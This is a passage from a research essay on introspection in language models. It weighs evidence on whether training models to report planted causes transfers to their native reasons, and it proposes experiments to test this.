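An explanation adapter may learn to describe how a fine-tuned model differs from the original. A native reason is part of the original model, so there may be no difference to describe. Minder and colleagues' results strengthen this worry, because the differences in narrow model organisms are easy to read, while chat training produces few that are comparably readable.

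Training often fails to transfer even from one planted cause to another. Ferrara's adapters rarely named states injected along new directions, and the trained Gemma 2 9B missed nearly all vectors made by the method least similar to the one used in training. Goel and colleagues' adapter for hidden topics could hardly describe invented news stories, although more varied training has since helped. Native reasons differ from planted ones in more ways than these planted causes differ from each other, so transfer to native reasons is probably harder.

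The most encouraging result, the improvement in GPT-4o's reports of native preferences, could also come from common sense and better use of the scale.

On present evidence, the case against seems stronger for adapters that describe what fine-tuning changed. The question is more open for reports of stable preferences, because a model can report random weights, which no outsider could guess, and the same training also improved its reports of native preferences. The evidence still lacks a native preference that an outsider couldn't guess.

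### An experiment that could decide

Researchers could start by looking for surprising native reasons in an open model. They would have it make thousands of choices between flats, job applicants or products, changing one detail at a time, such as the order of the options or the length of a description. Some details would affect the choice even though people and other language models had predicted they would not. The position of the stockings in Nisbett and Wilson's experiment is a good example of such a detail. The researchers would confirm the effects on new choices and add an equal number of details that make no difference, to count false positives.

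They would then train the model on reports of planted causes only, mixing plenty of unrelated text into the fine-tuning to weaken the traces. They would check that the native effects were still in place, then ask the model what had influenced its choices. A copy trained on scrambled reports would show how much of any improvement came from learning the format. A second model, trained on the same planted causes and asked to predict the first model's choices, would show how much came from general knowledge.

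If the first model identified the surprising effects more accurately than both, with few false positives, its training on planted causes would have transferred to reasons that nobody planted. The researchers could then remove one of the effects, for instance by training the model to ignore the order of the options, and ask again. The training examples must not tell the model that it ignores the order. If its reports were grounded, the model would stop mentioning the order. The researchers would also have to check that its reports of the other effects stayed the same.

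An easier first step would be to take a model trained only on planted preferences and test it on Li and colleagues' questions about hints. The correct answers are easy to measure, and the untrained model tends to deny that hints matter, which leaves plenty of room for improvement. The most informative questions would be those where the model has to say whether the hint changed its answer, because knowledge of the subject isn't enough to answer them correctly.
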